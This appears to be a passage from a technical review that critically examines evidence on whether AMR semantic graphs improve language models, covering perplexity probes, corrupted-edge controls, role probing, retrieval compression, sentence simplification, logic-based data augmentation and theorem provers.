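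Deleting the same words from a text-only prompt would be a useful comparison. If the score fell faster without the graph, GPT-4 must have been using the graph to fill gaps in the text. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that GPT-4 needs the text, but not whether it uses the graph.

### Checking GPT-4's reasoning

GPT-4's written answers are better evidence that it reads the graphs. On PAWS, Jin and colleagues prompted it to compare the two graphs before giving its verdict, then checked 50 answers by hand. GPT-4 listed the similarities and differences with 95% precision and 98% recall, but its verdict was consistent with its list only 80% of the time.

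That means about ten inconsistent verdicts. With only 50 pairs, the true rate of consistency could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

The accurate lists suggest that GPT-4 could read PENMAN notation at least partly. But comparing two strings is easier than understanding them, and GPT-4 could report that the doctor is :ARG0 in one graph and :ARG2 in the other without knowing that :ARG0 of pay-01 is the payer.

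Jin and colleagues attribute the inconsistent verdicts to the last step, where GPT-4 has to turn a correct comparison into a judgement. That may be right, but an accurate list of differences doesn't settle whether two sentences are paraphrases. In one PAWS pair, a defendant tries "to remove and open the vault" in the first sentence and "to open the safe and then to remove them" in the second. The list should include the changes from vault to safe and in the order of events, and GPT-4 then has to decide which matter.

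GPT-4 had the sentences as well as the graphs, and Min and colleagues found that sentences with the same meaning often have very different graphs. For some of the inconsistent verdicts, GPT-4 may therefore have rightly relied on the text over the graphs. Jin and colleagues don't report how many of those verdicts were correct.

### The perplexity probe

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure whether a graph gives a model any relations that it can't get from the sentence alone. If it does, the model should predict a plain-English description of those relations much better when given the graph.

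The experiment started with 300 random examples from PAWS. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 discarded sentences that were too simple, such as "I saw a dog", because a description of the relations would nearly repeat the sentence. That left 178. Claude then turned each remaining sentence's graph into a description, with roughly one short statement per relation. In an example from its instructions, a graph about a gift becomes "John gave a book. The recipient of the book was Mary."

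The models under test, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, did not write anything. Nguyen and colleagues gave them the sentence, an instruction to break it down into events, participants and relations, and one worked example. They then calculated the probability that the model assigned to each token of Claude's description. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(r_i \mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1},\, \text{input})\Big)$$

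Here r₁ to r_N are the tokens of the description. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The input was the sentence alone, the sentence with its graph, or, as a control, the sentence with only the graph's nodes. For "'Captain' was hulked in 1739, and eventually broken up in 1762", the control lists concepts such as hulk-01, ship and break-up-08, along with the ship's name and the two years.

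For Llama without fine-tuning, perplexity was 4.42 with the sentence alone, 3.72 with the node list and 3.64 with the graph. The node list contains no role labels or arrows, but it lowered perplexity by 0.70, about nine tenths of the 0.78 fall with the graph.

For Qwen without fine-tuning, perplexity was 19.11 with the sentence, 14.91 with the graph and 14.34 with the list. The list lowered perplexity more than the full graph did, so the relations seem to have made the description slightly harder to predict.

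Nguyen and colleagues also tested models that they had fine-tuned in three ways, with five seeds each.

| Model and training | Text only | Text plus graph | Text plus node list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Llama, PAWS text | 3.58 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Llama, PAWS text and graphs | 3.66 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Llama, AMR-to-text, then PAWS with graphs | 4.66 | 4.20 | 4.24 |
| Qwen, none | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 |
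| Qwen, PAWS text | 5.10 | 4.47 | 4.55 |
| Qwen, PAWS text and graphs | 5.07 | 4.29 | 4.37 |
| Qwen, AMR-to-text, then PAWS with graphs | 3.98 | 3.79 | 3.79 |

The full graph beat the list in six of the eight rows, but never by more than 0.10. If unfamiliar notation had kept the models from using the relations, training them to turn graphs into sentences should have increased the graph's advantage over the list. But after that training, the advantage was only 0.04 for Llama and zero for Qwen.

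Nguyen and colleagues conclude that AMR gives these models no relational knowledge beyond what they already infer from the text, as the redundancy argument predicts.

### Problems with the probe

Claude wrote the descriptions from the graphs, which should favour the text-plus-graph condition. For example, the sentence about the Captain never mentions a ship, but the parser added one, so the description may mention it too. If the parser assigns a role wrongly, the description will probably repeat the mistake, which is easier to predict for a model that has read the same graph. This advantage makes it more striking that the graph's relations add so little.

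The node list has the opposite problem, because it reveals some of the structure. It follows the order of the graph, so each date comes after the event it belongs to. In the list for the Captain, a stray "s" comes right after break-up-08. It appears to be the ship's variable, left over from where the graph refers back to the ship. A model could infer from this that the ship was broken up. The list may do well partly because it keeps such traces of the relations. A stricter control would remove leftover variables and shuffle the nodes.

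Averaging over all the tokens could also hide a real effect. Most words in a description are easy to predict from the sentence, whoever did what. In "The recipient of the book was Mary", the name at the end depends on the roles, but "of", "the" and "was" do not. For untuned Llama, the relations save about

$$\log_2 \frac{3.72}{3.64} \approx 0.03 \text{ bits per token}$$

if we treat the average perplexities as coming from one typical description. Over 40 tokens, that adds up to about 1.3 bits, slightly more than the answer to one yes-or-no question. It could mean that the graph resolves one uncertain role per description, or it could be noise. Measuring perplexity only on the words that name participants would be a sharper test.

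Perplexity also depends heavily on style. Training Qwen on PAWS text to say whether two sentences are paraphrases cut its text-only perplexity from 19.11 to 5.10. Qwen is unlikely to have learned that much about semantic roles from yes-or-no answers, so the original 19.11 probably shows mainly that Qwen assigned low probability to short, plain statements of this kind. The instructions also differ slightly, because only the prompts with a graph or list include a line inviting the model to use the supplement.

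The study also tested only two models of about the same size, on 178 sentences chosen from a single dataset because they were complicated. The results may not apply to much weaker models or to specialised text.

Even a perfect version of the probe would measure only how well a model predicts statements about one sentence, while reasoning requires combining such statements. A model might correctly predict that Mary received the book and still fail to identify who has it after three more people pass it on. The probe can't rule out that a written graph would help with this. The evidence against it comes from the task scores, such as the lack of any consistent gain on LogiQA's reasoning questions.

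### Tests with corrupted edges

A stronger control would keep the graph's format and vocabulary and make only the relations wrong. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), which is about knowledge graphs in reinforcement learning, describes one way to do this. A program leaves each relation label in its place and shuffles the nodes at the two ends of the arrows. The number of arrows stays the same, and each node starts and ends as many arrows as before. Here is what this could do to the graph for "The boy wants to go":

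| Original | Shuffled |
|---|---|
| ARG0(want-01, boy) | ARG0(want-01, go-02) |
| ARG1(want-01, go-02) | ARG1(go-02, boy) |
| ARG0(go-02, boy) | ARG0(want-01, boy) |

The shuffled graph has the same concepts and labels, but it wrongly makes "go" an agent of "want". If a correct graph helps a model because of its relations, shuffling them should remove the gain. If the gain comes from the vocabulary or the formal style, both graphs should help equally. Nobody seems to have published this test for AMR graphs in a language model's prompt.

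The closest evidence on AMR is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of flawed and corrected graphs. Their corrections may have changed concepts as well as relations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relations.

Researchers have run cleaner tests on older systems that answer questions with a knowledge graph. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, used two systems that combine BERT with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as that a child may be in a classroom. They trained each system on the correct graph, froze it, and then corrupted every edge before testing. These are the accuracies of the simpler system on OpenBookQA, the science questions that AMR-SG also answered, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life:

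| Graph at test time | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph (separate text-only model) | 62.00 | 53.41 |
| Original | 66.80 | 56.87 |
| Relation labels swapped between edges | 67.00 | 53.42 |
| Edges moved to unrelated nodes | 66.60 | 53.42 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 66.80 | 52.21 |
| Graph's vector replaced with zeros | 64.80 | 53.10 |

On OpenBookQA, the system kept its whole gain with the wrong labels, the wrong connections or almost no edges. Even with zeros in place of the graph, it stayed 2.8 points ahead of the text-only model, more than half of the original 4.8-point gain. Those 2.8 points can't come from the graph's contents at test time, but training with a graph may have changed how the system handled the text.

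On CommonsenseQA, the same corruptions eliminated the gain, so the system depended on the graph's content. But the graph did not have to make sense to people. Raman and colleagues trained a program to replace relation labels with implausible ones while keeping accuracy high. With this graph, the system scored 55.21 and kept about half of its gain.

These results don't transfer directly to AMR, because ConceptNet adds facts that the question lacks and a trained graph encoder processes them. But they show that a system can benefit from a graph without using its relations as a person would, and that this can vary between datasets.

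### Semantic roles inside the model

If graphs are redundant, models trained only on text should already represent who did what to whom. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular kind of information from a model's internal states.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models from scratch to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. They then froze the main layers and trained a linear probe to find the answers to questions about roles. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", one question is "Who took a walk?" As a baseline, they trained the same probe on layers with random weights. The table gives F1 scores. Model sizes exclude the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens.

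| Model size | Random layers | Pretrained, frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Pretraining on word prediction raised scores on questions about roles by 12 to 19 points, even without any role labels. Fine-tuning on the questions added another 8 to 21 points. In the two largest models, slightly less than half of the total improvement came from pretraining.

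The embeddings in the "frozen" models could still change while the probe was being trained, so Griffiths and Musolesi ran a stricter test that held nearly all the embeddings fixed. The pretrained layers still had a statistically significant advantage over random ones in the two largest models.

They also looked for individual neurons that respond to the doer of an action and disabled them before fine-tuning. This lowered the score on questions about the doer by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models but raised it by 14.4 points in the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, but tests on GPT-2 and Pythia, two openly available model families, showed a similar trend. Larger models seem to spread role information over many neurons, so they probably have no distinct internal counterpart of :ARG0.

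Many roles in ordinary text are easy to guess because only one participant could be the doer, as when a dog takes a walk. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, removed this shortcut by using events in which either participant could be the doer. They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with the reversed sentence, "The author saved the lawyer". Only the passive would have the same AMR graph as the original.

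In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, the internal representation of a sentence was closer to that of the same sentence with its roles reversed than to that of its passive version, even though reversing the roles gives the opposite meaning. People rated the passive version as more similar to the original. The models' sentence representations therefore depend more on grammatical form than on roles.

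The roles might still be present in a less prominent form. To test this, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical patterns, and trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences have the same giver and recipient. They tested each classifier on patterns absent from its training data. Guessing would score 0.5, and most classifiers using the models' hidden units scored below 0.6. The best used a layer of GPT-2, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on the patterns.

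BERT's attention heads, which control how much each word's representation draws on the other words, gave much better results. A classifier using the weights of a single head reached 0.79. For comparison, about 70% of people rated sentences with matching roles as more similar than sentences with reversed ones. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the giver than to the recipient in most of the patterns. BERT can therefore extract roles, even though they have little influence on its representation of the whole sentence.

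The weak results for hidden units may partly reflect the method. Denning and colleagues represented each sentence by the state at a single token, usually the full stop, but role information may be stored with the individual words. The task is also hard for a linear classifier, which must judge whether two sentences match rather than find the giver in one. And the models had been trained only to predict words, not to follow instructions.

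Neither study tested the models that gained nothing from AMR, but those models can clearly use roles when a task requires it. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, for example, did very well on PAWS after fine-tuning on text alone. This fits the probing results if pretraining makes roles available and fine-tuning trains a model to use them. A graph would then add little, even if the model's overall sentence representation reflects grammar more than roles.

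A more direct test would run a role probe on one of these models, sentence by sentence, and then add AMR graphs to its input. If the graphs are redundant only where the model already encodes the roles, they should help on the sentences where the probe fails. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

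## Systems that compute on the graph outside the model

A graph can help a model even when it isn't part of the model's input. AMR-SG, for example, used graphs only to choose which facts to give the model. Some newer systems for large language models also handle the structure outside the model. A program uses it to select, split or rewrite text, or to prove a conclusion, so the model doesn't have to interpret the notation. Most papers on these systems report gains, but it is often unclear whether the meaning representation produced them.

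### Selecting concepts from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Much of their text is usually irrelevant. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Compressing Long Context for Enhancing RAG with AMR-based Concept Distillation*, replaced the documents with lists of concepts taken from their AMR graphs. Their program works in five steps:

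1. It parses each document and separates the graph into sentences.
2. It visits the nodes of each sentence depth-first, following one branch to its end before starting the next, and ignores the relations.
3. It reassembles names and dates, which AMR splits into pieces, and prefers an entity's Wikipedia title to other versions of its name.
4. It deletes very common concepts and the category nodes that AMR adds, such as city-district.
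5. It changes the remaining concepts back to the document's own wording, which restores details such as tense.

One document is about Alexander Rinnooy Kan of Amsterdam, who worked as a mathematician at Spectrum Encyclopedia in 1972–73. Its concept nodes are "Alexander Rinnooy Kan, Amsterdam, work, mathematics, Spectrum Encyclopedia, 1972, 1973". The model has to guess how these are related. The list resembles the node-only control that Nguyen and colleagues used, except that here the list replaces the text.

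Shi and colleagues tested the method on PopQA and EntityQuestions, two sets of short factual questions about people, places and things. They kept only documents that contain the answer and grouped the questions by how many such documents each had, from one to ten. The average accuracies given here are their main score, the area under the accuracy curve across these groups, divided by nine. For LLaMA-2 13B, the concept lists raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 79.6% on PopQA and from 70.2% to 78.2% on EntityQuestions. The lists also shortened the documents by more than 60%.

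This average exaggerates the benefit because the groups differ greatly in size. On PopQA, 2,045 of the 3,364 questions have one or two documents, and only 70 have ten. With concept lists, GPT-Neo 1.3B scored 12.7 points lower on questions with one document and 14.3 points higher on questions with ten. This counts as an overall gain in the area score. If every question counts equally, the lists lowered GPT-Neo 1.3B's accuracy by about 9 points, and all eight models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM families lost about 7 to 11 points. LLaMA-2 7B still gains about 7 points, but the 13B version gains only about 1.

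When the researchers ordered the concepts by visiting the nodes at random, accuracy usually fell, but only slightly. Since the method also discards the relations on purpose, any benefit must come mainly from which words it keeps.

The team's next paper, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Concept than Document*, chooses those words differently. It scores each concept by how hard the AMR parser found it to predict:

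$$H(v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{P(s_j)}$$

Here s₁ to s_m are the tokens that make up concept v, and P(s_j) is the probability that the parser gave token s_j. A concept gets a high score if the parser gave it a low probability. The program then uses a t-test with a loose threshold of 0.3 to keep concepts whose scores differ enough from the document's average. The aim is to keep improbable concepts, but the published test is two-sided, so it would also keep concepts that are unusually easy to predict.

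This paper has better baselines than the first. One is TF-IDF, which picks words that are frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. Two others, Selective Context and LLMLingua, use a language model to delete predictable text. The table shows average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, again calculated as the area divided by nine.

| Input | PopQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 77.9 | 82.7 |
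| Summary by a language model | 61.3 | 56.8 |
| Keywords from a language model | 67.4 | 74.9 |
| TF-IDF | 72.3 | 69.7 |
| Selective Context | 79.7 | 60.6 |
| LLMLingua | 82.6 | 88.1 |
| AMR concepts | 84.0 | 90.4 |

The AMR concepts did best, but LLMLingua, which uses no meaning representation, achieved about 77% of their gain on PopQA and 70% on EntityQuestions. AMR therefore adds one or two points over ordinary compression.

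Compression may have helped Llama by changing how it responded to the prompt, for example by making a direct answer more likely, rather than by removing distracting text. Llama's largest gain on PopQA, 12.5 points, was on questions with a single document, where there should be the least irrelevant text. LLMLingua gave a gain of 11.8 points on the same questions. Qwen3 32B's baseline is even harder to explain. It averaged only 28% on PopQA with the full documents, although it is newer and larger than Llama 3.1 8B and every document contained the answer. Its gain of almost 12 points with AMR may partly reflect a problem with generating or scoring its answers.

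*CoCR-RAG* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a third version, in which LLaMA-2 13B turns the concepts back into short sentences before a model answers the question. All 12 answering models did better with these sentences than with the full documents on both datasets. When LLaMA-2 13B was also the answering model, its average accuracy on PopQA rose from 79.2% to 85.1%, compared with 83.6% for LLMLingua and 83.8% for Selective Context. These averages cover questions with one to eight documents.

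The sentences restore relations between the keywords, but LLaMA infers these relations instead of taking them from the graph. Given "doctor, pay, actor", it could write that the doctor paid the actor or the reverse. It might also add facts about a famous person from its training data. Having LLaMA write sentences from keywords from another source could show whether AMR matters, but the paper doesn't include this test.

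None of the three papers tests a program that simply lists a document's names, dates and main verbs. Such a program would be a strong competitor, because the answers are often names, which AMR concept lists also preserve. All three papers also exclude documents that don't contain the answer, although filtering out such documents is a large part of the problem in real searches. The redundancy that Nguyen and colleagues found in AMR's relations doesn't count against these systems, because they never show those relations to the model.

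### Splitting long sentences

Syntactic simplification means rewriting a complicated sentence as several simple ones without changing its meaning. Here the relations do matter, because a program needs them to decide which participants belong with which event. Yao, Guzhva and Barbosa (2024), in *Semantic Graphs for Syntactic Simplification*, built a system called AMRS³ that cuts up a sentence's AMR graph using three rules:

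- An event with more than two arguments gets its own smaller graph.
- If a participant appears again, the program repeats only details such as its name, not everything the sentence says about it.
- If an event is attached to a participant by an inverse role such as :ARG1-of, as in many relative clauses, the program reverses the arrow and makes the event the root of a new graph.

AMRBART, which can both parse text into AMR and generate text from AMR, then writes a sentence for each small graph. In one of the paper's examples, about a river, the part of the graph under flow-01 becomes "It flows through the town of Yeovil", and the part under join-01 becomes "It joins River Parrett."

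Yao and colleagues tested the system on 938 artificial sentences from the WebSplit dataset and 1,104 extremely long ones from Orlando, a collection of writing about literary history. They measured how well the rewrites preserved meaning using BERTScore recall, which compares word vectors from the original and the rewrite and gives a perfect copy a score of 1. Clause length is the average number of words in a main clause, including any dependent clauses.

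| System | Orlando, meaning | Orlando, clause length | WebSplit, meaning | WebSplit, clause length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 1.00 | 157.25 | 1.00 | 16.57 |
| AMRS³ | 0.73 | 12.00 | 0.81 | 8.92 |
| AMRS³ without the third rule | 0.79 | 18.17 | 0.86 | 12.26 |
| DisSim | 0.74 | 11.15 | 0.87 | 8.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 12.65 | 0.90 | 7.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 7.89 | 0.84 | 6.69 |

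DisSim is the most useful baseline because it also splits sentences by rule but works from English grammar instead of a meaning representation. It scored slightly better than AMRS³ on both measures for Orlando and clearly better at preserving meaning on WebSplit. AMR's advantage is that AMRS³ needs only three rules to do roughly what DisSim does with 35. Yao and colleagues argue, but did not test, that these rules should transfer easily to other languages that have AMR parsers. But most of the difficulty is now in the parser and the generator, both of which needed training.

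GPT-3.5, prompted only to use simple sentences, preserved meaning better than AMRS³ on both datasets. AMR is at a disadvantage because it doesn't record tense or number, so the generator has to guess them. The evaluation is also limited because BERTScore may miss a swap of two participants and nobody rated the rewrites by hand.

Yao and colleagues also tried putting the graph in the prompt and found a small benefit on Orlando. Llama's meaning score rose from 0.74 to 0.78, but its clauses grew from 7.89 to 11.74 words. Since an exact copy gets a perfect meaning score, Llama may have scored higher because it simplified less. Giving Llama only the entities or only the predicates lowered its score to 0.70. Those lists might have done worse because they lacked relations or because each contained only half the concepts.

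In another experiment, they described the splitting procedure in pseudocode and had Llama carry it out step by step. Llama followed the steps for 99.8% of the Orlando sentences, but only 31.3% of the smaller graphs it produced were well formed, and 52.1% matched the output of the real program. On WebSplit the match was 66.0%. This is a good reason to compute on the graph outside the model, since an ordinary program carries out the same steps without mistakes.

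### Editing graphs to make training data

A program can also edit a graph to produce a new sentence. In *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning*, Bao, Peng and colleagues (2023) used this to teach models which sentences are logically equivalent. Their method, AMR-LDA, parses a sentence into a graph, edits the graph according to one of four logical laws, and uses an AMR-to-text model to generate the new sentence.

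| Law | Formula | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | A → B ≡ ¬B → ¬A | If Alan is kind, then Bob is clever. | If Bob is not clever, then Alan is not kind. |
| Implication | A → B ≡ ¬A ∨ B | If Alan is kind, then Bob is clever. | Alan is not kind or Bob is clever. |
| Commutation | A ∧ B ≡ B ∧ A | Alan is kind and Bob is clever. | Bob is clever and Alan is kind. |
| Double negation | A ≡ ¬¬A | The bald eagle is strong. | The bald eagle is not weak. |

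AMR makes these edits fairly easy. It marks an "if" clause with :condition, so for contraposition the program swaps the two halves and adds :polarity - to each. Words such as "never" and "nothing" also become :polarity -, so the program doesn't need a separate rule for each word. To make a non-equivalent sentence, the program adds or removes a negation at random, producing, for example, "Alan isn't kind if Bob is clever."

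The model first learns to tell the two kinds of rewrite apart. For an original sentence s, an equivalent sentence s⁺ and a non-equivalent one s⁻, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \frac{\exp h(s,s^+)}{\exp h(s,s^+) + \exp h(s,s^-)}$$

where h is a score that should be high when two sentences are equivalent. The loss is small when the equivalent pair scores much higher than the other pair. Bao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on each task as usual.

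They compared AMR-LDA with two other ways of generating extra training sentences. AMR-DA uses AMR to paraphrase sentences without applying logical laws. LReasoner, from *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), applies logical laws but uses syntax and templates instead of AMR. The table gives test accuracy for two BERT-like models on LogiQA and ReClor, a set of logic questions from graduate admission tests.

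| Extra training data | RoBERTa, ReClor | RoBERTa, LogiQA | DeBERTa, ReClor | DeBERTa, LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.20 | 34.50 | 70.46 | 39.62 |
| LReasoner | 53.66 | 34.81 | 70.70 | 28.51 |
| AMR-DA | 53.93 | 37.22 | 75.90 | 30.10 |
| AMR-LDA | 56.86 | 38.14 | 77.63 | 39.88 |

AMR-LDA scored highest in every column, but the cause of the gain varies. On ReClor, paraphrasing alone produced 5.4 of DeBERTa's 7.2-point gain, so most of that gain didn't require logic. Paraphrasing produced only 0.7 of RoBERTa's 3.7-point gain, which suggests that the laws helped. On LogiQA, AMR-LDA barely changed DeBERTa's accuracy, while the other two methods lowered it by about 10 points. A few paraphrases seem unlikely to do so much damage, so the training may have been unstable.

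The comparison with LReasoner doesn't show that AMR helped, because Bao and colleagues also used more laws. A fair test would apply the same four laws without AMR. *LFC-DA* (Li, 2025) shows that this is possible. Li's program uses a grammatical parser to turn sentences into propositional formulas, searches for new formulas that follow from them by a set of rules, and has a large language model express the results in English. For instance, it can derive "the ground gets wet" from "if it rains, the ground gets wet" and "it rains". Li reports that the resulting data improved accuracy on ReClor and LogiQA, so AMR isn't essential to the approach.

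Some of the sentences AMR-LDA treats as equivalent differ in meaning. An eagle that is not weak, for example, may be of average strength rather than strong. Swapping the halves of an "and" sentence can also change the order of events, as in "He fell and broke his leg." The method works only on single sentences and propositional logic, so it can't handle arguments that depend on words like "every" and "some".

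Bao and colleagues also used the program to add rewritten sentences to the prompts of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and report that this improved the models' reasoning. One answer option, for example, says that anyone who can write essays on a word processor has keyboarding skills. The program adds the contrapositive, that people without keyboarding skills can't write essays on a word processor, which is easier to match with the passage. The added sentence does part of the deduction for the model, so it offers more help than a graph of the original sentence would. However, LReasoner had already extended passages with implied statements without using AMR.

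Higher scores on these datasets may not reflect better reasoning, either. The thesis *Developing And Assessing Language Models For Logical Reasoning Over Natural Language*, which also covers AMR-LDA, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on versions of ReClor and LogiQA with shuffled options or altered correct answers. Shuffling the options should not affect a model that has worked out the logic.

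### Handing formulas to a prover

The last design moves the most reasoning out of the model. A language model translates the premises and the question into first-order logic, and a theorem prover or similar program works out the answer. In the experiments where Zhang and colleagues put logical formulas in the prompt, the model still had to do the reasoning.

Suppose the premises are that every boy who wants to go goes, that Sam is a boy, and that Sam wants to go. A correct translation is

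$$\forall x\,\big(\text{boy}(x) \wedge \text{wantsToGo}(x) \rightarrow \text{goes}(x)\big),\quad \text{boy}(\text{sam}),\quad \text{wantsToGo}(\text{sam})$$

and a prover can derive goes(sam) with certainty. But if the model writes the last premise as wants(sam, going), the prover treats it as unrelated to wantsToGo and can't reach the conclusion. It will also fail if the argument depends on an obvious fact that nobody stated, such as that bachelors are unmarried. The reasoning is exact, so nearly all the risk lies in the translation.

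*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak et al., 2023) sends the solver's error messages back to the model so that it can correct its formulas. It reports average improvements of 39.2% over ordinary prompting and 18.4% over chain-of-thought prompting across five datasets. Error messages catch badly formed formulas, but not well-formed formulas that misstate the text. *LLM-ARC* (Kalyanpur et al., 2024) addresses this by having the model write tests along with its logic program. A reasoning program runs the tests and reports any failures to the model, which then revises its work. The system reached 88.3% accuracy on FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems that people wrote in fairly natural English.

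*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence about where a prover helps. It tested GPT-4 on FOLIO and on ProofWriter, whose problems consist of simple, artificial sentences. On ProofWriter, GPT-4 scored 26 points higher with the prover than with chain-of-thought prompting. With the prover, even StarCoder+, a much weaker model with 15.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4's chain-of-thought score by 10 points. On FOLIO, GPT-4 did about equally well with either method. The prover is just as exact on both datasets, so the difference probably comes from translating the English into logic, which is harder when the sentences are more varied and leave more unsaid.

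These comparisons include a baseline without formulas, and exact computation is the most natural explanation for the gain on ProofWriter. They don't show that AMR would help, since the model writes the logic directly from the text. AMR would be a poor substitute for that logic because it omits most quantifier scope, which a prover needs. The results come from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models became common. Reasoning models make fewer mistakes in plain English, which should shrink the prover's advantage on short problems. But they may also translate text into logic more accurately, which would help the prover. Only a comparison of current models with and without the prover would show which effect is larger.
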